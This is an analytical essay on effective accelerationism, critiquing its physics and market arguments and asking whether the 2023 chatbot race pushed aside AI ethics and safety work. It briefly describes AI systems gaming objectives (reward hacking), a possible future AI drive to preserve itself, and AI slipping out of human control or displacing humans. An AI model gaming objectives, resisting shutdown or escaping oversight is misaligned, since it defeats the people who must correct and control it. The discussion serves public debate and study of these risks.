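# Effective accelerationism and whether commercial speed displaced AI ethics and safety in 2023

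## The three camps, the companies and what displacement would mean

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than regulators. It became widely known in 2023, when Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic raced to release chatbots after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Critics of the industry argue that commercial speed pushed aside the people who worked on AI's harms and dangers. The movement's rise in the same months suggests a link, but a company can rush out a product for profit alone, so evidence that ethics and safety lost ground in 2023 does not by itself show that e/acc contributed.

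### AI ethics and AI safety before ChatGPT

AI ethics is work on the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and lack of accountability. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) gives the example of a system that refuses women a credit card limit it would grant to a man with identical qualifications. The field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI ethics researchers as tracing such failures to the society around the software, because a model trained on records of past discrimination repeats it at scale. These researchers therefore ask whose interests a system serves, and they seek remedies in regulation, in institutions that can hold developers to account, and in involving the people affected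 in design.

AI safety is work on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe, including human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shaped its early ideas. In a standard example, a superhuman machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the solar system into paperclips. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the worry closer to ordinary engineering by listing five research problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Another was how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Many writers call this field "alignment", after the task of making an AI's goals match human ones. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, supplied much of the field's money and many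 of its recruits.

Both fields had people in universities and in the major AI companies, though Piper found alignment teams at fewer of the companies. The safety field was tiny, with three or four hundred people worldwide working directly on the catastrophic risks, according to estimates from 2022. Ethics was better established in industry, often through responsible AI teams, the company staff who find and reduce the harms of its AI products. A month before ChatGPT appeared, Heikkilä (2022) reported in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* that burnout was spreading in these teams. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, described regular breakdowns and a medical leave.

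AI ethics and AI safety researchers were already quarrelling before 2023. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, told students that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson was joking and had worked on safety at OpenAI for only five months, but Häggström (2024) judged that the joke held more truth than one might wish. Part of the hostility was political, since ethics researchers were mostly on the left and safety researchers were often centrists or libertarians. The deeper disagreement was about how likely AI is to escape human control. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually allow AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this in the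 foreseeable future negligible or nil.

If the chance of extinction from AI is negligible, all the funding and press coverage it receives comes at the expense of people AI is already hurting. Ethics researchers made this complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. If the chance is real, working on bias alone looks like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, a comparison that Bristow and colleagues report from the safety camp. They also warn that both portraits are caricatures, and that the camps overlap considerably and have internal dissent. The two camps were closer to agreeing that commerce crowds out caution than their treatment of each other suggested. Members of both name competitive pressure as a root cause of harm and believe that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously.

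### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The best-known clash between ethics staff and an employer came well before the chatbot race. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out. The dispute concerned a paper on large language models, the text-generating systems on which chatbots run. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks that Gebru and her co-authors raised:

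- the energy and money that training consumes;
- training text too vast for anyone to audit for bias;
- research effort drawn away from models that might understand language, or work with less data;
- the ease with which fluent text could deceive people.

Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) describes what followed. Gebru asked a vice president for an explanation and said that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. She also told an internal email group that writing reports on how few women Google hired would probably change little, because nobody there would be held accountable. The next day, Google emailed her that it could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave. Gebru called this a firing.

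Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", that it ignored relevant research, and that reviewers had only a day to read it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, replied that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter.

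Language models already helped to run Google's search engine, its main source of income, so the paper concerned a core part of the business. The episode is good evidence that ethics staff could come into conflict with company interests two years before ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition, because Google faced no pressure from a rival chatbot in December 2020 and the email about hiring is another possible reason for the break. Any count of the departures in 2023 has to allow for how often such conflicts were already happening.

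### The movement, the companies and the calendar

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the launch of effective accelerationism to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, its chief adversary along with AI safety. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Verdon argued from thermodynamics and evolution that the free market should find the uses of each new technology, and that heavy regulation slows civilisation down. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, endorsed the movement. Its founders did not reject all safety work. Another founder, posting as Bayeslord, called reliability engineering valuable and wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" to lose.

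Each of the five companies had its own reasons to move fast. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, which made ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built those models into its own products. Google had invented the transformer, the design all these systems use, and had a search business to defend. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outsiders download its Llama models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, sold a chatbot called Claude.

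None of these companies was part of the movement, although commentators have often grouped them with it. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Prospect described the affair as an apparent contest between "doomers" and accelerationists. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) more usefully distinguishes people who fear the far future, people who fear present harms, and people concerned with revenue or national security. Someone in the last group may never have heard of e/acc. The field has not become simpler since. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing voices where many people see two sides.

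The main events, in order:

- **May 2022:** Beff Jezos announces effective accelerationism.
- **September 2022:** Meta disbands its Responsible Innovation team.
- **November 2022:** the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** Microsoft launches a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and Google announces its own, Bard.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude.
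- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems.
- **May 2023:** leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **July 2023:** seven companies, these five among them, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **October 2023:** Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
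- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **December 2023:** Forbes reveals that Verdon is Beff Jezos.

### Four things that ethics and safety could have lost

Displacement means that product competition caused ethics or safety to lose influence, resources or attention. Failing to grow as fast as the business does not count. Because a team can lose one kind of influence and keep another, the question is easier to test in four parts.

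A company's release decisions would be evidence of displacement if it shortened or skipped a review, or launched over its reviewers' recorded objections, and cited a rival's launch as the reason in its own documents. A launch over objections is not enough by itself, because reviewers object to many things and managers may have overruled them just as often without competitive pressure. Evidence against displacement would include products that companies held back or changed on safety grounds while competitors moved ahead, or reviews that grew longer as competition increased.

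Evidence of displacement would be a cut to staff, money or research that fell harder on ethics and safety than on the rest of the company and followed a competitor's move. Managers blocking publication to protect a product would also be evidence. The evidence is weaker if the cuts fell equally across the company, or if the staff moved into product groups and continued the same work. Meta's cut of September 2022 shows how hard this is to judge. The company disbanded a team that looked for ethical problems in its products, but Fortune (2022) attributed the decision to cost-cutting amid a slumping share price and shrinking profits. The cut also came before ChatGPT's release.

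Displacement is harder to judge in public attention, because more than two camps were competing for it. Displacement would mean that coverage of products crowded out coverage of harms. The pause letter is evidence against this, since it drew heavy press coverage and more than 30,000 signatures, though Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Some ethics researchers attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers. If they were right, ethics lost attention in 2023 to safety rather than to commerce. That would be a real loss, but it would count as displacement only if the companies had promoted talk of extinction because it suited them, which some critics suspect.

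In government policy, strong evidence of displacement would be a rule that officials dropped, weakened or postponed after companies argued that it would make them lose the race. New binding rules, or new public bodies with the power to test models, would be evidence against displacement. Voluntary promises are consistent with either conclusion, since a government may treat them as a first step or accept them in place of a law. A company's request for regulation is also weak evidence. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with the government, but The New Atlantis records the suspicion that large AI companies were courting regulators for their own advantage.

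### The baseline problem

All four tests need a starting point, and the choice of starting point can change the answer. Suppose a company employs 100 people, ten of them on safety, and two years later employs 400, with 20 on safety. The safety team has doubled, but its share of staff has halved from 10% to 5%. Its share falls whenever it grows by a smaller factor than the company, however much it grows. Whether size or share matters more depends on the team's work. Twenty people are better placed than ten to solve a single research problem, but if they must review every launch and launches have quadrupled, each person has twice as many to review.

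*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that output of AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but made up only about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022 and also put the share at 2%. The share therefore appears roughly stable, although rounding to a whole percentage point could hide an increase by half, from 1.6% to 2.4%. ETO's broad definition of safety research also includes work on fairness and gender bias, so its totals cannot show whether one camp gained at the other's expense.

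Ethics and safety may also have had little influence to lose. The New Atlantis suggests that people in technology had supported AI safety mostly out of "symbolic goodwill", much as a financier might support the arts. If so, the race of 2023 displaced nothing and only revealed how weak that support already was. Gebru's case and the burnout in responsible AI teams are some evidence for this view. But it cannot be the default assumption either, because a company that had never faced a serious rival had never had to choose between caution and market share. Testing for displacement means finding out whether anyone inside these companies could stop or delay a product before November 2022, and whether they still could a year later.

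Even a clear before-and-after difference would not establish the cause. ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX failed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange, had also founded the FTX Future Fund, which the EA community had been counting on. By Aaronson's account, his fortune went from $15 billion to less than nothing in two days, and the fund ceased to exist. Venture capital funding had also fallen sharply during 2022. A safety project that closed in early 2023 may have lost its donor, and an ethics team may have been cut in a general round of layoffs, both for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

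### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show that, given certain payoffs, firms in a race would cut precautions even if every one of them would rather not, but it cannot show that Google or OpenAI faced those payoffs. That requires evidence from actual cases, and most of it comes from journalists who spoke to departing staff or obtained internal documents. Their reports can establish that something happened and what the participants thought the reason was. But the sample is skewed, because people who lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than people who won it, and a launch that safety staff quietly held back rarely makes news.

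Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and lawsuits bring out messages that executives wrote before they knew how things would end, though each side picks the messages that help it. Outsiders can compare what a company did with the standard it set for itself in a dated written commitment, but a broken commitment does not show why the company broke it. Counts of papers, staff or days of testing show the size and direction of a change but not the motive for it. Surveys record what people noticed or believed. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving randomly chosen readers a story about extinction and then asking how much they worry about bias, but readers answering a questionnaire are in a very different position from executives with a launch date.

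To show that the movement itself had an effect, one would have to identify a person with the power to decide who encountered its argument and then decided differently. Evidence of this would be a release, a budget or a rule that changed in a way commercial interest alone does not explain. An "e/acc" in an investor's online profile is evidence only that the investor sympathized with the movement.

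## The effective accelerationist argument and how well it holds

Beff Jezos (Verdon) and Bayeslord described their founding notes as a quick list of points after several conversations, so some of the links between the points are missing. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Life results from it, and evolution is a special case of it.
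2. Intelligence is a faster form of the same process. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to the companies and institutions that are most useful to civilisation.
3. By Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness. A civilisation should therefore keep variance high and let people try many technologies, companies and ideas.
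4. Central control reduces variance. It also fails on its own terms, because no regulator can model anything as complex as a society.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilisation, mainly by leaving new technology to free markets.

### What England's physics shows

Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and under the second law of thermodynamics the total never falls. Living things can be highly ordered without breaking this law because the heat they give off adds more entropy to their surroundings than they lose by becoming ordered. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the minimum heat an organism must give off to copy itself, which depends on how fast the organism grows, how long its parts last and how much order it creates.

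For an *E. coli* bacterium that divides every 20 minutes, the minimum is about 75 to 85 units of heat for each peptide bond, the link that holds proteins together. (One unit is the typical energy of thermal jostling at the cell's temperature.) The bacterium actually gives off about 220 units, less than three times the minimum, which England thought remarkably efficient. The result sets a minimum on the heat that replication releases and gives no reason to think that nature favors releasing more. DNA, for example, has a higher minimum than RNA because it lasts longer. England estimated that a simple reaction that can copy RNA releases too little energy to copy DNA at the same speed.

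Verdon and Bayeslord rely on a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered particles in a bath at constant temperature while an outside force does work on them. They started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks had published in 1999, which compares the probability of a path with the probability of the same path in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / T)

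Here Q is the heat released along the forward path and T is the temperature in the same units. If Q is ten times T, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why a billiard ball slows down on the cloth and never speeds up by drawing the heat back out.

Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, and Crooks's relation is the source of that exponential. But it compares a path only with its own reverse. As Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, points out, a system may still be more likely to take a completely different path from the same starting point. To compare two outcomes B and C that both start from A, Perunov and colleagues needed four terms:

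ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = size + reversibility + average heat − fluctuations

Each term is a difference between B and C:

- size compares how many microscopic arrangements count as each outcome;
- reversibility compares the chances of getting back to A, which are higher when there are fewer barriers in the way;
- average heat compares the heat released on the way, divided by T;
- fluctuations correct for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

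Releasing more heat makes an outcome more likely if the other terms stay fixed, but they often don't. Suppose B releases 50 units more heat than C, and getting back from B is e^60 times less likely than getting back from C, with no other difference. The total is 50 − 60 = −10, so C is about 22,000 times as likely as B even though it releases less heat. Perunov and colleagues acknowledged that working out the chances of reversal takes complete knowledge of the system, and that anyone who had it could simply run a detailed simulation.

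Later results are mixed. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a simple quantum system in which the most organised state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released the most heat. Marsh cites a chemical reaction, simulated by England and two colleagues, that ended in states less able to absorb work than the earlier ones. England was also more careful than many of his admirers, and warned in a 2015 paper that the most likely result of driving a system hard is sometimes "a pile of broken shards" and not a vibrating goblet. His work supports a tendency in some driven systems under some conditions, not a law about which futures the universe favours.

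### Stretching the physics to a civilisation

Verdon and Bayeslord do not specify what would count as the temperature, the heat bath or the outside force for an economy. Their extension of England's theory to companies and states is therefore an analogy and does not follow from his equations as they stand.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, finds no error in England's derivation and objects only to how e/acc extends it. Trees and bare soil both turn sunlight into heat, so releasing heat gives a tree no clear advantage. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does but is lifeless. The universe as a whole does not meet the theory's conditions, since as far as anyone knows no outside force is driving it.

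Entropy would also be a strange thing to aim for. Black holes hold vastly more of it than stars or living things do. A civilisation might use all the energy of its galaxy and then stop two small black holes from merging to protect an inhabited planet. The contributor estimates that this rescue would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in the present age of the universe, so its whole existence would count as a failure if entropy were the goal.

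One reader objected that the essay uses unfavourable examples. Sunlight passes through a box of air 100 metres above the ground, so anything in the box that absorbed light would release more heat than the air does. The objection has some force for the origin of life, which needs only one suitable place. But it gives no reason to expect a whole planet, let alone a civilisation, to develop in one direction.

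Verdon has kept the claim but changed what he measures. He argued in December 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that people are far better at producing heat than a rock of the same mass, and that physics makes a "better and grander" future statistically likely, but nothing in the equations corresponds to "better". The founding notes contain a similar jump, from matter that turns free energy into entropy to civilisations that turn free energy into "utility".

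The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon for the podcast Manifold in July 2026. By then Verdon was talking mostly about persistence. He said that every system acts to keep itself in existence, and that the systems that succeed capture more free energy and become more intelligent. He drew on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes organisms as minimising a quantity also called free energy. Friston's quantity measures roughly how badly an organism's model of the world fits what it senses, not the energy available from fuel, so the shared name does not connect the two theories. Verdon said he was working on papers with people from Friston's school, and these may provide the connection.

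He also told Hsu that the "ultimate good" is more intelligence for civilisation, which depends on both total power and the intelligence produced per watt. His company, Extropic, is trying to increase the latter. That is a reasonable aim, but a civilisation that pursued it could become more intelligent while using less energy, so energy use cannot be the measure of progress.

### Whether Fisher's theorem applies to markets

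The comparison of capitalism with intelligence has a respectable history outside physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no single planner could collect. But markets do not automatically direct resources to whatever is most useful to civilisation. Prices reflect what people can pay, so a drug for a disease of the poor may be very useful and still attract no investment. A factory may also grow because it does not pay for the harm its smoke does to its neighbours.

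The biologist Ronald Fisher stated his theorem in 1930. In modern terms, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the differences in reproductive success that offspring reliably inherit. The population geneticist George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher meant only the direct effect of selection while the environment stays the same. Average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse, and competitors can make it worse for each other. Verdon and Bayeslord's version mentions only "the variance in fitness", leaving out both the restriction to inherited differences and the assumption of a constant environment.

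The arithmetic also works for companies, and the economist Stan Metcalfe applied it to competing firms in the 1990s. Suppose half of an industry grows by 2% a year and half by 8%, for an average of 5%. After a year the faster firms have a larger share, which raises the average by about 0.09 percentage points. If the rates are 0% and 10%, the average is again 5% but rises by about 0.24 points, so wider differences speed up selection. As the faster firms gradually take over, however, the differences between firms shrink, so an industry needs a steady supply of new ideas to keep improving. This selection argument is the best part of the e/acc case, and it does not depend on thermodynamics.

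Fisher's theorem works less well as a guide to AI policy. A company's growth in one year is often partly luck, which does not carry over to the next. More seriously, "fitness" in this calculation just means growth. Suppose two AI companies are identical except that one skips two months of safety testing and sells its product sooner. If customers do not notice, the theorem predicts that the less careful company will gain market share and that careful testing will become rarer. Someone who fears that competition displaces safety could therefore cite the theorem as evidence.

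Hsu raised another problem, suggesting that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as they could get if somebody kept the risk of disaster for humanity as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the inventions that change everything are also rare surprises, and suppressing surprises would prevent them too. He also compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing.

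The comparison works when one failure doesn't bring down the rest. If a hundred start-ups each risk bankruptcy, most can fail while the survivors make everyone better off. But if each of a hundred companies independently took a 1% risk of a catastrophe that ended the experiment for everyone, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, and adding more companies would raise it. It is also sometimes possible to prevent bad surprises without preventing good ones. For example, a government can forbid the release of a dangerous virus without ending biological research.

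### Whether central control must fail

Verdon and Bayeslord distrust regulators partly because, they argue, regulators have only crude models of what their rules will do, and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. They add that even total surveillance would not allow accurate control, because a small change in a chaotic system can have large effects later. And when a few people at the top control everything, one corrupt person can damage the whole system. Verdon later added an example from quantum computing, his old field, where designers spread each piece of information over many parts so that no single fault can destroy it.

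These are good arguments against planning an economy or choosing which kinds of AI should succeed, but they are weaker against narrow rules. An official who requires a company to test a model before release, or to report accidents, does not need to predict the future of society. The argument from concentrated power also counts against a market with a few dominant AI companies. Verdon accepts this, and supports open-source AI partly because it spreads capabilities.

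When Fridman asked how likely AI was to kill most people, Verdon refused to give a number, on the grounds that nobody can predict such a complex, chaotic system in that much detail. If so, it is hard to see how he can be confident that faster development will turn out well. He answered that the laws of physics are the one reliable guide and that they favour growth, but England's work does not support the second claim.

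Verdon's position on rules has softened slightly. In 2023 he said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected customers to create demand for independent auditors. Even liability requires courts and laws, and it deters a company only up to the value of what the company can lose. In 2026 he told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he had once wanted pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was necessary. He argued that because little information reaches the top, those at the top should impose only a few simple controls, much as a central bank sets one interest rate. He could imagine "some regulation for AI" on that model, but still preferred none until people understood how the technology works.

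### From what is likely to what is right

Even if all the science held, it would only describe what tends to happen, whereas the conclusion is about what people should do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. A commenter under the founding notes gave the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, because the "will of the universe" is that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the biology, but the patient still has no reason to accept the decision.

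One defence comes from an e/acc thread on X, which a forum user copied under the heading *For people who don’t want to go to twitter, heres the thread*. The writer equates what ought to be with what is probable, and admits to confusing two definitions on purpose. The writer then argues more seriously that people get their values from their culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow. Even if this is true, it predicts only which values will be common. If survival made values right, then a world government that banned private AI and outlasted its rivals would have been right to do so. Verdon told Hsu that he would rather die than let something like that happen.

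He told Fridman more directly that the process that produced life and civilisation "is good and we should keep it going", and called this the core thesis of e/acc. This fixes the logical problem, because the argument now includes a value judgement as well as facts, but physics cannot provide the defence that this judgement needs.

Verdon also argued that we have a responsibility to continue the process because it created us. But the process also created smallpox, and few people regret eradicating it. His other reason was a duty to the much larger number of people who could live in a bigger civilisation. This is a serious moral argument, but many effective altruists make it and draw the opposite conclusion about risk, because extinction would prevent all those people from ever living.

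In 2026 Verdon also attacked the main alternative, the view that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. He argued that pain is a rough signal of a threat to our survival, so it makes more sense to aim at survival directly. He also argued that aiming at pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, which is an old and fair objection to counting only pleasure. But even if pain evolved as a warning, it does not follow that pain matters only as a warning.

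If physics guaranteed growth, a movement to promote it would also be unnecessary. The LessWrong contributor remarks that someone who falls from an aeroplane does not have to decide whether to obey gravity. Verdon replies that nobody can stop progress, but that people can still avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". This advice is sensible, but it assumes that suffering matters, and earlier in the same interview he had dismissed suffering as something that has no place in physics.

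### Andreessen's case without the physics

Most of what e/acc's supporters want does not depend on any of this. The movement's founders explained their views in a March 2023 online discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023); "pmarca" is Andreessen's handle. The founders summed up their core principles as a belief that competition and capitalism drive progress. They said it was better to contribute to the "techno-capital machine" than to give control to "a few hall monitors".

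Andreessen made a similar case in two 2023 essays, "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. He promised a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist. The manifesto names "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as parts of a campaign against technology, so its targets include both AI safety and AI ethics.

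The first argument is that if AI will cure diseases, slowing it down lets people die whom it could have saved, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder". Its weak point is the assumption that going faster does not raise the risk of disaster. If a new system would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean 100,000 more deaths. But if testing during that year also cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save a million lives on average. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off, and the results depend heavily on the numbers they assume.

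Andreessen also argues that regulation protects incumbents, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story about "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies who want licences to keep out smaller rivals. His example is American banking reform after 2008, which he says left the largest banks larger than before.

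Regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. A rule that costs every company $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Andreessen has an interest in the matter too, because his firm invests in start-ups, though that does not make the argument wrong. But the effect depends on how officials write the rule. Verdon complained to Fridman that, after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, everybody would have to register their graphics chips with the government, but the order's main reporting duty for general AI models applied only above 10^26 computing operations in training. Outside estimates put that threshold beyond any model released by then, and a threshold that high affects the largest companies rather than start-ups.

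Finally, competition is supposed to make AI companies careful. Sellers who disappoint their customers lose them, whereas a monopoly or a government agency need not care. Verdon similarly told Fridman that the market would select for AI systems that are reliable, safe and obedient, because businesses do not want to be responsible for a product that misbehaves. This is plausible for faults that buyers can see, such as a chatbot that invents legal cases. It is less plausible when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, or when it is too rare for buyers to notice before they purchase. Unlike the thermodynamic claim, this one can be tested against the record of 2023. If Andreessen and Verdon are right, companies under more competitive pressure should have taken more care over their products.

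Andreessen's case does not depend on Verdon's physics and partly conflicts with it. Verdon and Bayeslord treat AI as a continuation of life, subject to the same selection. Andreessen dismisses the fear of extinction, arguing that AI is not alive and is no more likely than a toaster to develop a will of its own. Verdon offered a more cautious reassurance in 2026. He said that current systems have little interest in preserving themselves because they start up, do some work and shut down, but that this could change.

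### Nick Land and the question of human succession

The idea that technology and capitalism are a single process that no one controls comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. At the University of Warwick in the 1990s, Land described capitalism as an intelligence assembling itself out of human society. His essay "Meltdown" (1994) opens with a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth and predicts that nothing human will survive the near future. Verdon and Bayeslord use "technocapital singularity" for the end point of the process they want to speed up, and their notes credit Land, in a footnote, with the view of capitalism as intelligence. Verdon's favourite word, "hyperstition", which means a belief that helps to make itself true, comes from the group around Land at Warwick. Andreessen's manifesto credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine".

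E/acc drew mostly on Land's picture of capitalism, not on Land's later politics. After 2016, according to The New Atlantis, some people in technology turned to Land's writings and to a blogger who wanted to replace liberal democracy with monarchy. Verdon, by contrast, defends free speech and warns against concentrated power, and an informal Twitter poll found e/acc supporters about evenly split between left and right. E/acc also replaced the dread in Land's picture of capitalism with optimism, but that change in mood leaves open what eventually happens to people.

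Andreessen's reassuring answer is that the techno-capital machine "works for us", as do all other machines. But Verdon and Bayeslord wrote in 2022 that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life, and that parts of the movement, Verdon included, are post-humanist. They argued that intelligence would have to move into something other than bodies to spread to the stars, and compared the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Studio Dirt similarly described the movement as concerned for "whatever consciousness" might follow ours.

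Even people who share this view should care a great deal whether the machines that might replace us are conscious. Verdon and Bayeslord say there is no need to worry, because evolution would favor conscious intelligences over unconscious "zombie" ones. They offer no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness gives an advantage. The LessWrong contributor similarly argues that the best possible replicator might be a mindless maker of paperclips.

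In 2026, Hsu told Verdon that some people would not accept the end of humanity in exchange for anything. Verdon replied that humans could stay as they are and die out, change their own genes, or merge with machines, and that some machines would exist with no connection to humans. He expected all of these to happen and said he was "at peace" with it. He did not promise that humans would remain in charge. His motto was "accelerate or die", and he argued that people who build the future make it more likely that their genes and ideas will be part of it. That may be true, but people's ideas can survive without them, and most people who worry about extinction are worried about the people themselves.

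Fridman had asked about a version of this worry from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Verdon answered that humans currently control the selection, because companies run the systems that people find useful and switch off the rest, much as humans bred wolves into dogs. The comparison works for the present, but people could breed dogs only because they controlled the food and chose which animals had puppies. If companies find that they grow faster by letting AI systems choose, buy and improve other AI systems, usefulness to humans will no longer decide which systems survive, and an unregulated market would give companies strong reason to do this.

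## What its opponents argue

E/acc's opponents disagree with one another almost as much as with Verdon and Andreessen. AI safety researchers fear an irreversible catastrophe. Many AI ethics researchers see accelerationism and AI safety as related movements, despite their disagreements, and think both neglect the people AI harms today. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which technologies to speed up.

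### The pause letter, the shutdown and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

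Competition was central to the case. The letter described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote that they believed the labs would like to pause but might feel pressure from rivals to continue. A public promise by all the labs at once would relieve that pressure. This is close to the claim that competition displaces safety, but the institute gave no evidence from inside the labs to support its belief.

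The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Within days the list included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, along with some false names that the institute had to remove. The total later reached 31,810, but no frontier lab paused.

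Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME the same month, he predicted that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power used in training as algorithms improved.

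Under Yudkowsky's plan, governments would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even in a country with nuclear weapons. After critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional ones, which carried some risk of nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky's evidence included a boast by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the new Bing's effect on Google: "I want people to know that we made them dance". Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how little the industry understood the danger. The quote shows that Nadella wanted Google to react and enjoyed it when it did, but not what either company gave up to move quickly.

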